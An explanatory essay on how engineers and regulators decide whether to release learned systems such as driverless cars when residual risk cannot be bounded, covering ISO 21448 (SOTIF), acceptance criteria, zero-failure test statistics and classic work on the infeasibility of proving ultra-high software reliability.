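# Deciding whether to deploy learned systems whose remaining risk cannot be bounded

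## Residual risk and what it takes to bound it

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product after all of its safety measures are in place. Every product has some, and releasing a product means judging that its residual risk is low enough. For systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as the software that drives driverless cars, people often have to make that judgement without a well-founded upper limit on how often the system will cause harm.

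After a driverless car has passed every test its makers devised, someone must still decide whether to release it. At Waymo, the American company that runs driverless taxis, a Safety Board makes that decision. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who all work at Waymo, describe the process in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Specialists responsible for each test method write reports, a steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and the board decides. The board uses twelve criteria, including predicted collision rates, cybersecurity and compliance with traffic rules, and the company sets the targets before each evaluation begins. The board does not have a single figure for the total risk. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative sum over such different sources of harm is "not currently achievable", so the final weighing is qualitative.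 According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the industry has reached no consensus on how to make the case that a vehicle is ready.

### Risk and the level at which it becomes acceptable

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, take this definition from ISO Guide 51, a guide for people who draft safety standards, and also find it in ISO 26262, the standard on faults in car electronics. If one system scrapes a bumper once a month and another kills someone once a month, they fail equally often, but the second is far riskier. The automotive standards define harm as physical injury, though Salem and colleagues note that some people would also count property damage.

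Safety measures lower risk, but they sometimes fail, and they can add danger of their own. For example, an automatic brake triggered by a shadow may cause a rear-end collision. Residual risk includes both the risk left when safety measures fail and the risk they add. It also includes danger from a system that has no fault and works as designed but still misinterprets the road. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this last kind of danger and defines safety in this sense as the absence of unreasonable risk.

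An acceptance criterion is the level of residual risk, fixed in advance, above which an organisation considers the risk unreasonable and does not permit release. In European law, Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define its own acceptance criteria for the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and users for which the system is intended. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that in both this regulation and its United Nations counterpart, Regulation 157, the baseline is the risk of human driving, which the new system replaces. Even with this baseline, a criterion can be set in deaths per year or severe accidents per year, or can require only that the overall balance be positive, and it is not obvious how to convert one into another. Favarò and colleagues publish Waymo's criteria without the numerical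 targets because, they argue, industry and regulators must first agree what to measure.

### What counts as a bound

A bound is a justified claim, with a stated confidence, that a rate or probability of harm is no higher than a stated value. An estimate is weaker. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of the paper's simplified examples, a sensor detects every one of 1,000 representative pedestrians. The paper's estimate of the chance that the sensor misses the next one is 1 in 1,002. The upper limit that the same record supports at 95% confidence is about 3 in 1,000, three times as high. If the true miss rate were above that limit, the chance of detecting all 1,000 pedestrians would be less than 5%.

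Comparing the evidence with the acceptance criterion can have three results. A known high risk is one that the evidence places above the criterion, as with a detector that misses one cyclist in ten. A known low risk has a justified upper limit below the criterion. An unbounded risk is one for which nobody can defend an upper limit anywhere near the criterion, either because the test record is too short or because the assumptions behind the calculation do not hold. "Unbounded" describes the state of the evidence, so the true rate of harm may still be tiny.

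A risk that cannot be bounded may be high or low. Suppose the criterion is at most one harmful failure per million hours, and a system has run for 1,000 hours without any. A system that fails once per 100 million hours would almost certainly produce this record, but one that fails once per 10,000 hours, a hundred times more often than the criterion allows, would also produce it about nine times in ten. The record therefore barely helps to distinguish an excellent system from an unacceptable one. When the risk is known to be high, the organisation should repair the system or withhold it, and it loses little by doing so. When the risk is unbounded, refusal may keep a very safe system out of use, approval may release a dangerous one, and further evidence could favour either decision.

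Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. Strigini (2025), in a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that most large airliners have turned out to have low accident rates. The hard question at certification is whether a new type will be as safe, or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

Werling and colleagues separate uncertainty due to chance, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the lane, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. They do not consider the distinction crucial for calculating risk, because probability theory can handle both. That is fair as long as someone can put defensible probabilities on what is not yet known, but a risk is unbounded when no one can.

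### The zero-failure bound

The simplest way to bound the risk is to use the system for a long time and see no failures. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in miles, hours or requests. Suppose harmful failures occur at a constant average rate r per unit of exposure. If we divide a test of n units into m very small slices, the chance of a failure in any one slice is about rn/m, so the chance of no failures in the whole test is about (1 − rn/m)^m. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−rn).

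Now suppose the test ends with no failures and the tester wants to claim that the true rate is at most r. If the claim is false, the true rate is higher than r, and the chance of such a clean record was below exp(−rn). The tester chooses an acceptable chance of being fooled in this way, a, and tests for long enough that exp(−rn) equals a. Taking logarithms gives

n = −ln(a) / r

At 95% confidence a is 0.05, −ln(a) is 2.996, and the requirement is about 3/r. Read in the other direction, n units of failure-free exposure support an upper limit of about 3/n. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same formula to fatal accidents per kilometre. Higher confidence costs more exposure, though the price rises slowly:

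| Confidence | Failure-free exposure needed | Example: at most one failure per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69/r | 690 hours |
| 95% | 3.0/r | 3,000 hours |
| 99% | 4.6/r | 4,600 hours |
| 99.99% | 9.2/r | 9,200 hours |

Werling and colleagues give one failure per 1,000 hours as an illustrative tolerable rate for a lane-keeping assistant, whose occasional lapses an attentive driver can correct. Demonstrating that rate takes 3,000 hours of driving, which a manufacturer can manage. Without the driver, the tolerable rate falls by orders of magnitude and the required hours rise by the same factor. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that bounding the rate of road deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles.

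When a system is used in separate trials, each with failure probability p, the formula changes slightly to ln(a)/ln(1 − p). *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, where a failure means mistaking a child for an adult. Showing at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% requires 58.4, 597.6 or 1,496.3 under-age faces, which the paper rounds up to 60, 600 and 1,500, the same numbers that 3/p gives.

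Kalra and Paddock explain that the 95% describes the procedure, meaning that upper limits calculated this way will cover the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular car has a 95% chance of being safe enough. That claim would also have to account for what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

The derivation depends on four assumptions. The failure rate must be constant. Failures must be independent, so that one stretch of driving provides no information about the next. Each kind of situation must come up as often in testing as it will in service. And the system must not change during the test or afterwards.

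The assumption about representative testing does not hold for the car that passed every test its makers devised, because they chose many of those tests for being hard. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even full coverage of a list of scenarios leaves the risk per mile unknown, since coverage records which situations the testers tried and not how often each occurs on the road. Testers who know those frequencies can use them to weight the results and estimate the risk, but for most operational design domains they would have to find the frequencies first.

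Strigini accepts that assumptions of this kind are normally wrong but defends the calculation because it shows how much confidence a test record would justify under ideal conditions. If the record would not support a claim even then, the claim is overconfident. But a record long enough to satisfy the formula proves little if the assumptions fail, and the formula does not account for careful design. Strigini thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, but finds that their final confidence then depends heavily on their initial confidence.

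### Why learned components are hard to assure

A learned component is a part of a system, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing out as rules. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, use a slightly wider definition from the standard ISO/PAS 8800, which covers any model that draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Learned components lack most of the advantages of airbags, which Kalra and Paddock describe as far simpler than autonomous vehicles and as working under conditions that a laboratory can define and recreate.

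Failures are hard to count because nobody has a complete specification to count them against. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of the instruction to "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context, the operating mode and the measurement uncertainty. Until then, two testers can watch the same drive and disagree about whether it contained a failure. Werling and colleagues imagine a precise requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system meets it every time, so intensive testing will always find violations, and the traditional remedy of correcting every error found never ends.

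An open environment undermines the assumptions that the failure rate is constant and that the tests are representative. Developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, and a failure rate measured over a dry summer does not predict the rate on the first night of snow. Nolte and colleagues argue that this problem is not specific to learned systems, since a driving program written entirely by hand would operate in the same environment. They are right, so replacing the neural network with rules would not by itself bound the risk.

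Learned components differ from other components in how abruptly their behaviour can change. Nolte and colleagues attribute this to the strong nonlinearity that makes neural networks useful, because it means a slight variation in the input can change the output significantly. An engineer who tests a steel beam under two weights can reason about how it will behave under the weights in between. If a network recognises a pedestrian in one image, that is much weaker evidence that it will recognise the same pedestrian a step to the left, so each successful test supports conclusions about a narrower range of similar inputs.

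Failures also tend to cluster, which makes them less independent. If low sun blinds a detector, it endangers every crossing that evening, for every car in the fleet that runs the same software. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, gives each type of situation its own guarantee. The example of BMW's sensors shows how much can depend on assuming independence. Three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians out of 1,000, and the car brakes when any two of them report a pedestrian. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to react is about 1 in 90,000. Werling and colleagues estimate that reaching the same figure by testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops. The assumption therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of 100, but fog that degrades the camera and the lidar together would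 undo much of that reduction.

Developers often retrain learned components, partly because testing reveals weaknesses. Strictly speaking, a retrained component is a new system with no testing or operating experience of its own. Waymo repeats its readiness review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

It may still be possible to bound the remaining risk of some learned components. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* treats the complexity of the task, the data and the model as matters of degree, and a narrow task in a controlled setting may allow a credible claim about that risk.

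### Three cases and four kinds of rule

The problem changes with the setting, as three systems show. Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its driver fails to react, so it acts rarely and leaves a human in charge the rest of the time. A robotaxi fleet has no such driver, but it does have a defined territory, such as the operational design domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved for Waymo on November 21, 2025. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, has no comparable territory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of one developer, which commits to pausing if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" and leaves the final decision on deployment to its executive officers.

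Engineers and regulators have found four broad ways to decide whether to deploy a system when its remaining risk can't be bounded. They can withhold the system until someone can bound the risk. They can compare it with its baseline and release it if it causes less harm overall, a rule called positive risk balance. They can deploy it in stages, starting small and expanding as it builds a record of safe operation. Or they can rely on built-in design limits, established good practice and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In practice, organizations combine these approaches. Waymo's board, for example, compares predicted collisions with a human benchmark, caps the mileage of each new release, and supports the whole procedure with a safety case.

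## Unknown unsafe scenarios in the automotive standard

ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), is the automotive standard for dangers that remain when nothing is broken. For example, a car can fail to brake for a pedestrian because low sun blinds its camera, even though every part is working. The standard also covers situations of this kind that no engineer has thought of, which is what makes it original, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021).

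The standard carries some legal weight. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that German rules on autonomous vehicles treat compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. United Nations Regulation 157 requires assessors to be competent in the standard.

### Harm without a fault

ISO (2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, as when designers forgot an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a camera cannot see far enough. The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign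 look like a car. The braking can hurt someone only if a driver behind cannot stop in time.

The standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a system that needs supervision is steering. It excludes hardware and software faults, which ISO 26262 covers, as well as cyberattacks, deliberate abuse, and systems such as airbags for which engineers already have trusted methods.

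Learned components fit this scheme well. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) points out that a trained model is correct by construction with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Training can therefore succeed even when the examples leave out something dangerous. Salay and Czarnecki also calculated that, weighted by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends them, only about half of the standard's software verification and testing methods still apply without a specification.

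Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on that term. They propose defining it as "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", which would at least give testers a common basis for deciding what to count.

### The four areas

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. It uses the term "hazardous" for what this table calls "unsafe".

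| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers shrink area 2 by changing the design, for example by adding a radar that glare does not affect or restricting the function to speeds at which the camera sees far enough. They shrink area 3 by searching for unsafe scenarios they don't yet know about. Each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, where they can fix it, so a growing list of known problems can be a sign of progress. A car that never moved would empty both areas, so the white paper adds that the system must keep a reasonable level of availability.

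Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand scenarios that each occur once per billion kilometres together occur once per million kilometres. A scenario that occurs every 10,000 kilometres is a hundred times more frequent than all of them combined. A team can therefore remove hundreds of scenarios from its list and barely change the risk.

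The areas also differ between systems. Evening glare may be harmless for a car with lidar but deadly for one that relies on cameras, so one manufacturer's catalogue of unsafe scenarios does not apply to another's product.

### From specification to release

Engineers first specify the function (clause 5), then look for hazards and set acceptance criteria (clause 6). They may drop a hazard only if the people involved can generally control it or if it injures no one.

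*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how strict this filter is. Its example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. On a similar road beside the motorway, the car may misjudge its position and offer the function where it does not work. The possible injuries are severe but probably survivable, the situation is rare, and drivers can normally control it. ISO 26262 therefore requires no special safety measures, but ISO 21448 keeps the hazard under consideration because neither its severity nor the difficulty of controlling it is zero. Putze and colleagues object that this filter ignores how often a situation arises and that the standard does not explain why. The filter errs towards keeping hazards in, which seems sensible as a first step while nobody knows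 the frequencies.

Engineers next search systematically for insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7). The design passes this stage if its residual risk appears to be below the acceptance criterion and no known scenario poses an unreasonable risk to particular road users. The second condition matters because a system with a low average risk could still regularly overlook people in wheelchairs. If the design fails, engineers modify the system, restrict its use, hand more control to the driver or make misuse harder (clause 8), and start again.

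Once the design looks adequate, the team chooses its tests and sets validation targets (clause 9). A validation target is a value, such as the length of an endurance run without hazardous behaviour, that supports the claim that the system meets the criterion. The team evaluates known scenarios (clause 10) and unknown ones (clause 11), reviews all the evidence, and argues for or against recommending release (clause 12).

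Before release, the manufacturer must also define a process for monitoring cars in the field (clause 13). Reichenbächer and colleagues list events worth recording, including emergency reactions by the system and unexpected takeovers by the driver. The manufacturer can use monitoring to check whether its estimate of residual risk at release was accurate.

### What clause 11 accepts as evidence

Clause 11 requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the residual risk from unknown unsafe scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence". The manufacturer cannot write tests for scenarios that nobody has identified, but it can drive test cars over a long, representative distance and record failures whatever their cause. Test cars that cover a million ordinary kilometres meet unidentified scenarios about as often as customers will. The manufacturer can then use the record to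 put an upper bound on the combined rate of all unsafe scenarios without listing them.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reports that the standard lists 16 methods for this evaluation. They include exploring real roads, long-term fleet testing, and varying the parameters of scenarios systematically or at random. Fleet driving produces a rate of failures per kilometre. Varying parameters in a simulator may uncover far more failures per day, but like any scenario test, it can't produce such a rate without data on how often the scenarios occur in traffic.

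The clause leaves the manufacturer to determine the hardest quantities. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that the standard has no metric for the number or probability of unsafe scenarios and sets no minimum confidence level. Reichenbächer and colleagues read the standard as requiring statistical testing for unknown scenarios, while Putze and colleagues observe that clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require anyone to quantify risk. A manufacturer that sets only a qualitative criterion under clause 6 therefore has no number to test against under clause 11.

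Targets for individual parts of a system are looser still. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar detection, points out that the standard uses the term "performance targets" without defining it. Earlier research on such targets had not examined whether a system that meets one in one condition also meets it in another, and good performance in clear air is only weak evidence of good performance in fog.

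Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios, all published before 2023, and concluded that existing techniques did not produce scenarios that comply with the standard. They add that a proper release under the standard is impossible until researchers solve this problem. That claim is fair for a release that would rely only on generated scenarios, but too strong when the failure rate is measured by driving on roads.

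### Four rationales for an acceptance criterion

Manufacturers can justify an acceptance criterion in several ways. The standard lists four rationales and permits others.

| Rationale | Rule | What the manufacturer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | Which further measures are feasible, and their costs and benefits |
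| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | Do not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group in which it is lowest | Mortality statistics |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | Cause less harm overall than the baseline | The harm the system prevents and the harm it adds |
| GAMAB or GAME | Be at least as good overall as a comparable existing system | The safety record of that system |

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "at least as good overall". GAME replaces "good" with "equivalent". *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), from the French government's transport directorate (DGITM), translates GAME as "generally at least equivalent".

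The rationales can conflict. Positive risk balance would allow a system that kills some people if it saves more, but minimal endogenous mortality limits the deaths a system may add, regardless of its benefits. ALARP could block a system that already outperforms human drivers if its maker has left out a cheap improvement.

A criterion can also be a limit on the system's behavior rather than a rate of harm. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind. If drivers can handle the gust, that helps to justify a limit on how hard the system may steer.

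### The emergency-braking example

Annex C of the standard shows how to turn a criterion into a driving distance. Its example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason, which may cause the car behind to hit the braking car. The annex requires such false braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The figures below are invented for illustration.

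Suppose cars in one country drive 600 billion kilometres a year, and 200,000 rear-end collisions a year injure someone. The human benchmark is

600,000,000,000 km / 200,000 = 3,000,000 km per collision

The annex recommends using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which lengthens the interval and makes the criterion stricter. A safety factor can tighten it further. Without this factor, the system may brake falsely at most once per 3 million kilometres.

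*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examines this comparison. It is strict because most false braking would not cause a collision, but lenient because the benchmark counts some human collisions that an emergency brake cannot prevent.

The zero-failure bound then converts the tolerated rate into a required test distance. At 95% confidence, the test cars must cover about 9 million kilometres without a false braking. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard's example uses 67% confidence, which would reduce the distance to about 3.3 million kilometres. At 99% confidence, it would be 13.8 million.

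If the system brakes falsely even once during the test, it fails. The engineers cannot extend the test to make up for it, because every extra chance makes it more likely that a bad system will pass by luck. They could decide beforehand to allow one false braking, but the test would then have to cover about 14.2 million kilometres. A system that only just meets the criterion, braking falsely once per 3 million kilometres, would pass the 9-million-kilometre test only one time in twenty. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to be about 28 times better.

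The annex shortens the distance by recognising that most false braking hurts no one. It multiplies the rate of false braking by three conditional probabilities:

rate of harm = rate of false braking × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

Exposure here means being in a situation where the behaviour can do harm. Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver cannot stop in time in 10% of those, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. Then one false braking in a hundred leads to an injury (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01). The tolerated rate of false braking rises to one per 30,000 kilometres, and the driving distance required for 95% confidence falls from 9 million kilometres to 90,000.

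The test is now a hundred times shorter, but that reduction depends entirely on those three probabilities. If each is twice as high as assumed, a system at the permitted rate injures people eight times as often as the criterion allows. The annex assumes that the values come from field data. Putze and colleagues object that the values depend on the system being tested, since a car that drives mostly on highways or brakes unusually hard changes the traffic situation behind it.

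They also find that the formula omits some of the conditions its probabilities depend on and treats one hazardous behaviour as the only route to harm. Their counterexample is a sheet of ice on the roof of a truck. The automated car may follow too closely and be hit by the ice, or swerve to avoid it and get hit anyway. A limit on injuries from ice has to cover both routes.

Putze and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities over every identified combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This is more careful than counting false braking on the road, but it assumes that harm arises only through identified combinations, so it can bound only the risk in area 2. The road count also captures causes in area 3, as long as the test driving is representative.

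### Ten ways to shorten the drive

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the test distance, including the annex's conditional probabilities, and concluded that none could fully replace field testing. They describe their ratings as subjective. The negative result is somewhat more persuasive because Continental, a car supplier that would profit from shorter tests, funded the work and employs two of its authors.

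Several of the methods change the statistics. The simplest is to lower the required confidence, but doing so without a good reason only means accepting more uncertainty. Sequential testing lets engineers continue after a failure under rules fixed in advance, which helps when failures occur but rarely shortens a test without any. Its minimum distance is shorter than that of the zero-failure test at 99% confidence only if the engineers accept a chance of more than about 92% of rejecting a system that is good enough.

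Bayesian methods combine test data with what the assessor believed beforehand. One common starting assumption, Jeffreys' prior, would reduce the 9 million kilometres to about 5.8 million. The reduction arises because this prior gives more weight to very low failure rates, not because anyone has learned more about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until the field agrees on how to turn expert knowledge into a better one.

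Other methods collect more information per kilometre. Engineers can study a more frequent precursor of false braking, such as a false prediction of a collision, and estimate how often it activates the brake. They can measure the rate of a common precursor quickly, but still need data to link it to braking. Recordings from an older model help only if its false predictions resemble those of the new one. Extreme value analysis extrapolates from near misses to collisions. In published trials it agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving, but its results depended heavily on how the researchers measured a near miss. Betschinske and colleagues consider these two approaches especially worth pursuing because engineers also learn how the system goes wrong.

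Test drivers could also seek out difficult roads and correct the results for that choice, but Betschinske and colleagues found no study that quantified how much this would reduce the testing needed. Splitting a function among redundant channels works only if the channels do not fail together.

The remaining methods supplement or replace driving. Manufacturers already replay recorded drives through new software, which can spare them a new field test when only the software changes. If they replace or move a camera, the old recordings no longer match what it would capture. Scenario-based testing has wide support, but Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted way to convert a number of scenarios into kilometres and no threshold for sufficient coverage. They expect engineers to need some field driving in any case, to check that their scenarios cover what happens on the road.

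### Estimating what nobody has seen

Some researchers try to measure area 3 directly by estimating how much of traffic their data have missed. The classic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which comes from wartime codebreaking and is used by ecologists for undiscovered species. If f₁ types appear exactly once in a sample of n observations, the probability that the next observation belongs to a new type is about f₁/n. With 10,000 recorded scenarios and 50 types seen once, the next scenario has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a new type. The reasoning is that types seen only once were nearly missed, so their number indicates how many others were missed.

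Betschinske and colleagues describe related work on driving data. Hauer and colleagues calculate the probability that a scenario type of a given frequency is missing from a dataset. De Gelder and colleagues measure how completely a dataset covers the activities, such as lane changes, that make up scenarios.

These methods work well when a few types of unsafe scenario account for most of the danger. If ten types each occur once per 10,000 kilometres, a car meets one of them every 1,000 kilometres on average, and a million kilometres of representative driving will almost certainly reveal all ten. If there are instead 1,000 types that each occur once per million kilometres, the car still meets an unsafe scenario every 1,000 kilometres on average, but about 370 types remain unseen after the same drive. Even if engineers perfectly fix all the others, the car will meet one of the unseen types about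 every 2,700 kilometres.

A distribution with very many rare types has a heavy tail, and a real one would contain even rarer types. The Good–Turing estimate still correctly shows that a large share remains unseen, but that share shrinks very slowly. If the frequency of the k-th most common type falls in proportion to 1/k^1.25, halving the unseen share takes about 32 times as much driving. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that finding enough unknown unsafe scenarios may be economically infeasible, even when all the evidence on known hazards supports release.

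The estimates also depend on how narrowly types are defined, which can change the share of drives that count as new from almost none to all of them. They measure how often new types will appear, not how dangerous those types will be. No amount of data collected only by day will reveal what happens at night. Even if no type has appeared only once, the upper limit on the unseen share at 95% confidence cannot fall below the zero-failure bound of about 3/n. Showing a very low rate of harm this way therefore requires the same enormous distances.

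### What ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 add

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, as ISO 21448 was when it first appeared in 2019, before it became a full standard.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe the steps it adds. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component and link each one to requirements for the training and test data. They look for gaps in the data, test the component alone and as part of the larger system, and monitor it in use. If they modify the component, they must approve it again before it returns to service.

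For the hands-off function, such requirements are still far from a bound on risk. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that the component which recognises motorways should make at most one false classification per ten hours, or one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. For the whole function, they give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet that target, other safeguards, including the driver, would have to make 999 of every 1,000 false classifications harmless, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that they do.

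ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Betschinske and colleagues quote a November 2024 draft on Level 3 systems, which let drivers look away until the car prompts them to take over. The draft says "a similar amount of real-world test driving" is appropriate for these systems as for current Level 2 systems, which a driver supervises constantly. Test driving on that scale is affordable. But without constant supervision, the method in the draft's annex would require more driving, over a distance Betschinske and colleagues consider infeasible. Manufacturers that follow the draft's suggestion will therefore need evidence besides test distance to be confident in their systems.

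## Why testing cannot supply the bound

The impractical test distances in the automotive standards have a precedent in aviation. In the early 1990s, researchers calculated how long they would have to test flight software to show that it was safe enough, and asked whether any better method could shorten the test. Later work on driverless cars uses much of the same reasoning, with miles in place of hours.

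### A million years for one computer

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion.

Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the start. But nobody can predict when an input that triggers a fault will arrive, so failures still occur at random. If the chance of failure per input is constant, failures follow the same exponential law as in the zero-failure bound, and the mean time to failure has to be about

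10 hours / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Testing several copies at once divides the waiting time:

| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that such systems are expensive and that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Even the times in the table are too short to be convincing, because ten billion hours without a failure would support the requirement at only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence would take three times as long.

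### Fixing bugs and extrapolating the trend

Engineers usually fix each bug they find while testing a program, so the program improves. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it, so engineers can estimate the failure rate of the latest version without testing it from scratch.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data in an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. With one bug removed, one of the programs failed on 98% of its inputs. With six removed, it failed on about 1 in 1,300. On average, each fix divided the failure probability by about four. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second is allowed to fail on at most 2.8 in 10¹⁵ of them. If the trend continues, the program will reach that level once engineers have removed a total of 23 bugs.

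A bug can be removed only after it has appeared, and the 23rd bug would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years. Finding the last bug in each of the experiment's other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that a line fitted to six points still holds at failure probabilities eleven orders of magnitude lower.

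*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing, the system had failed 40 times, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, it had failed 130 times, and the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, less than four times the earlier figure.

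Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and fixing each of them helps less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces data that Adams collected on large IBM systems. In each of nine products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Like rare unsafe scenarios on the road, such faults can be dangerous in combination, even though removing any one of them makes almost no difference.

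A more serious objection for safety-critical software, according to Littlewood, is that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how much damage it could do. A cautious assessor therefore treats the repaired program as new and counts only the failure-free operation since the repair, which gives up the advantage the growth model was supposed to provide.

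### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect next from a program when the observer knows only that it has run for t₀ hours without failing since its last change.

They start with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives the test with probability exp(−λt₀), so after the test the observer weights each rate in proportion to that number. The chance of surviving a further t hours is exp(−λt), and averaging it over the weighted rates gives

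P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ t₀ exp(−λt₀) exp(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should put the probability of no failure at 91% for the next 100 hours, 50% for the next 1,000, and about 0.1% for the next million. To give even odds to a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first have seen a billion.

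Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is unrealistic, but they use it because a more common way of representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when the test has no failures. The choice makes little difference to the scale of the problem, since classical confidence limits are generally within a factor of ten of the Bayesian result unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

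### Why independently written versions fail together

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining ordinary components, and software engineers hoped to do the same. Three teams would each write a program from the same specification, and the aircraft would use the output that at least two of the programs agreed on.

If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one input per second, this gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without the assumption of independence, the probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100 per hour.

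Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and their failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent.

Two versions of a program tend to fail together partly because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are also harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably hard and the other version is more likely to fail too. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but they do so on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often. This happens even if the teams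 never communicate and share no mistakes.

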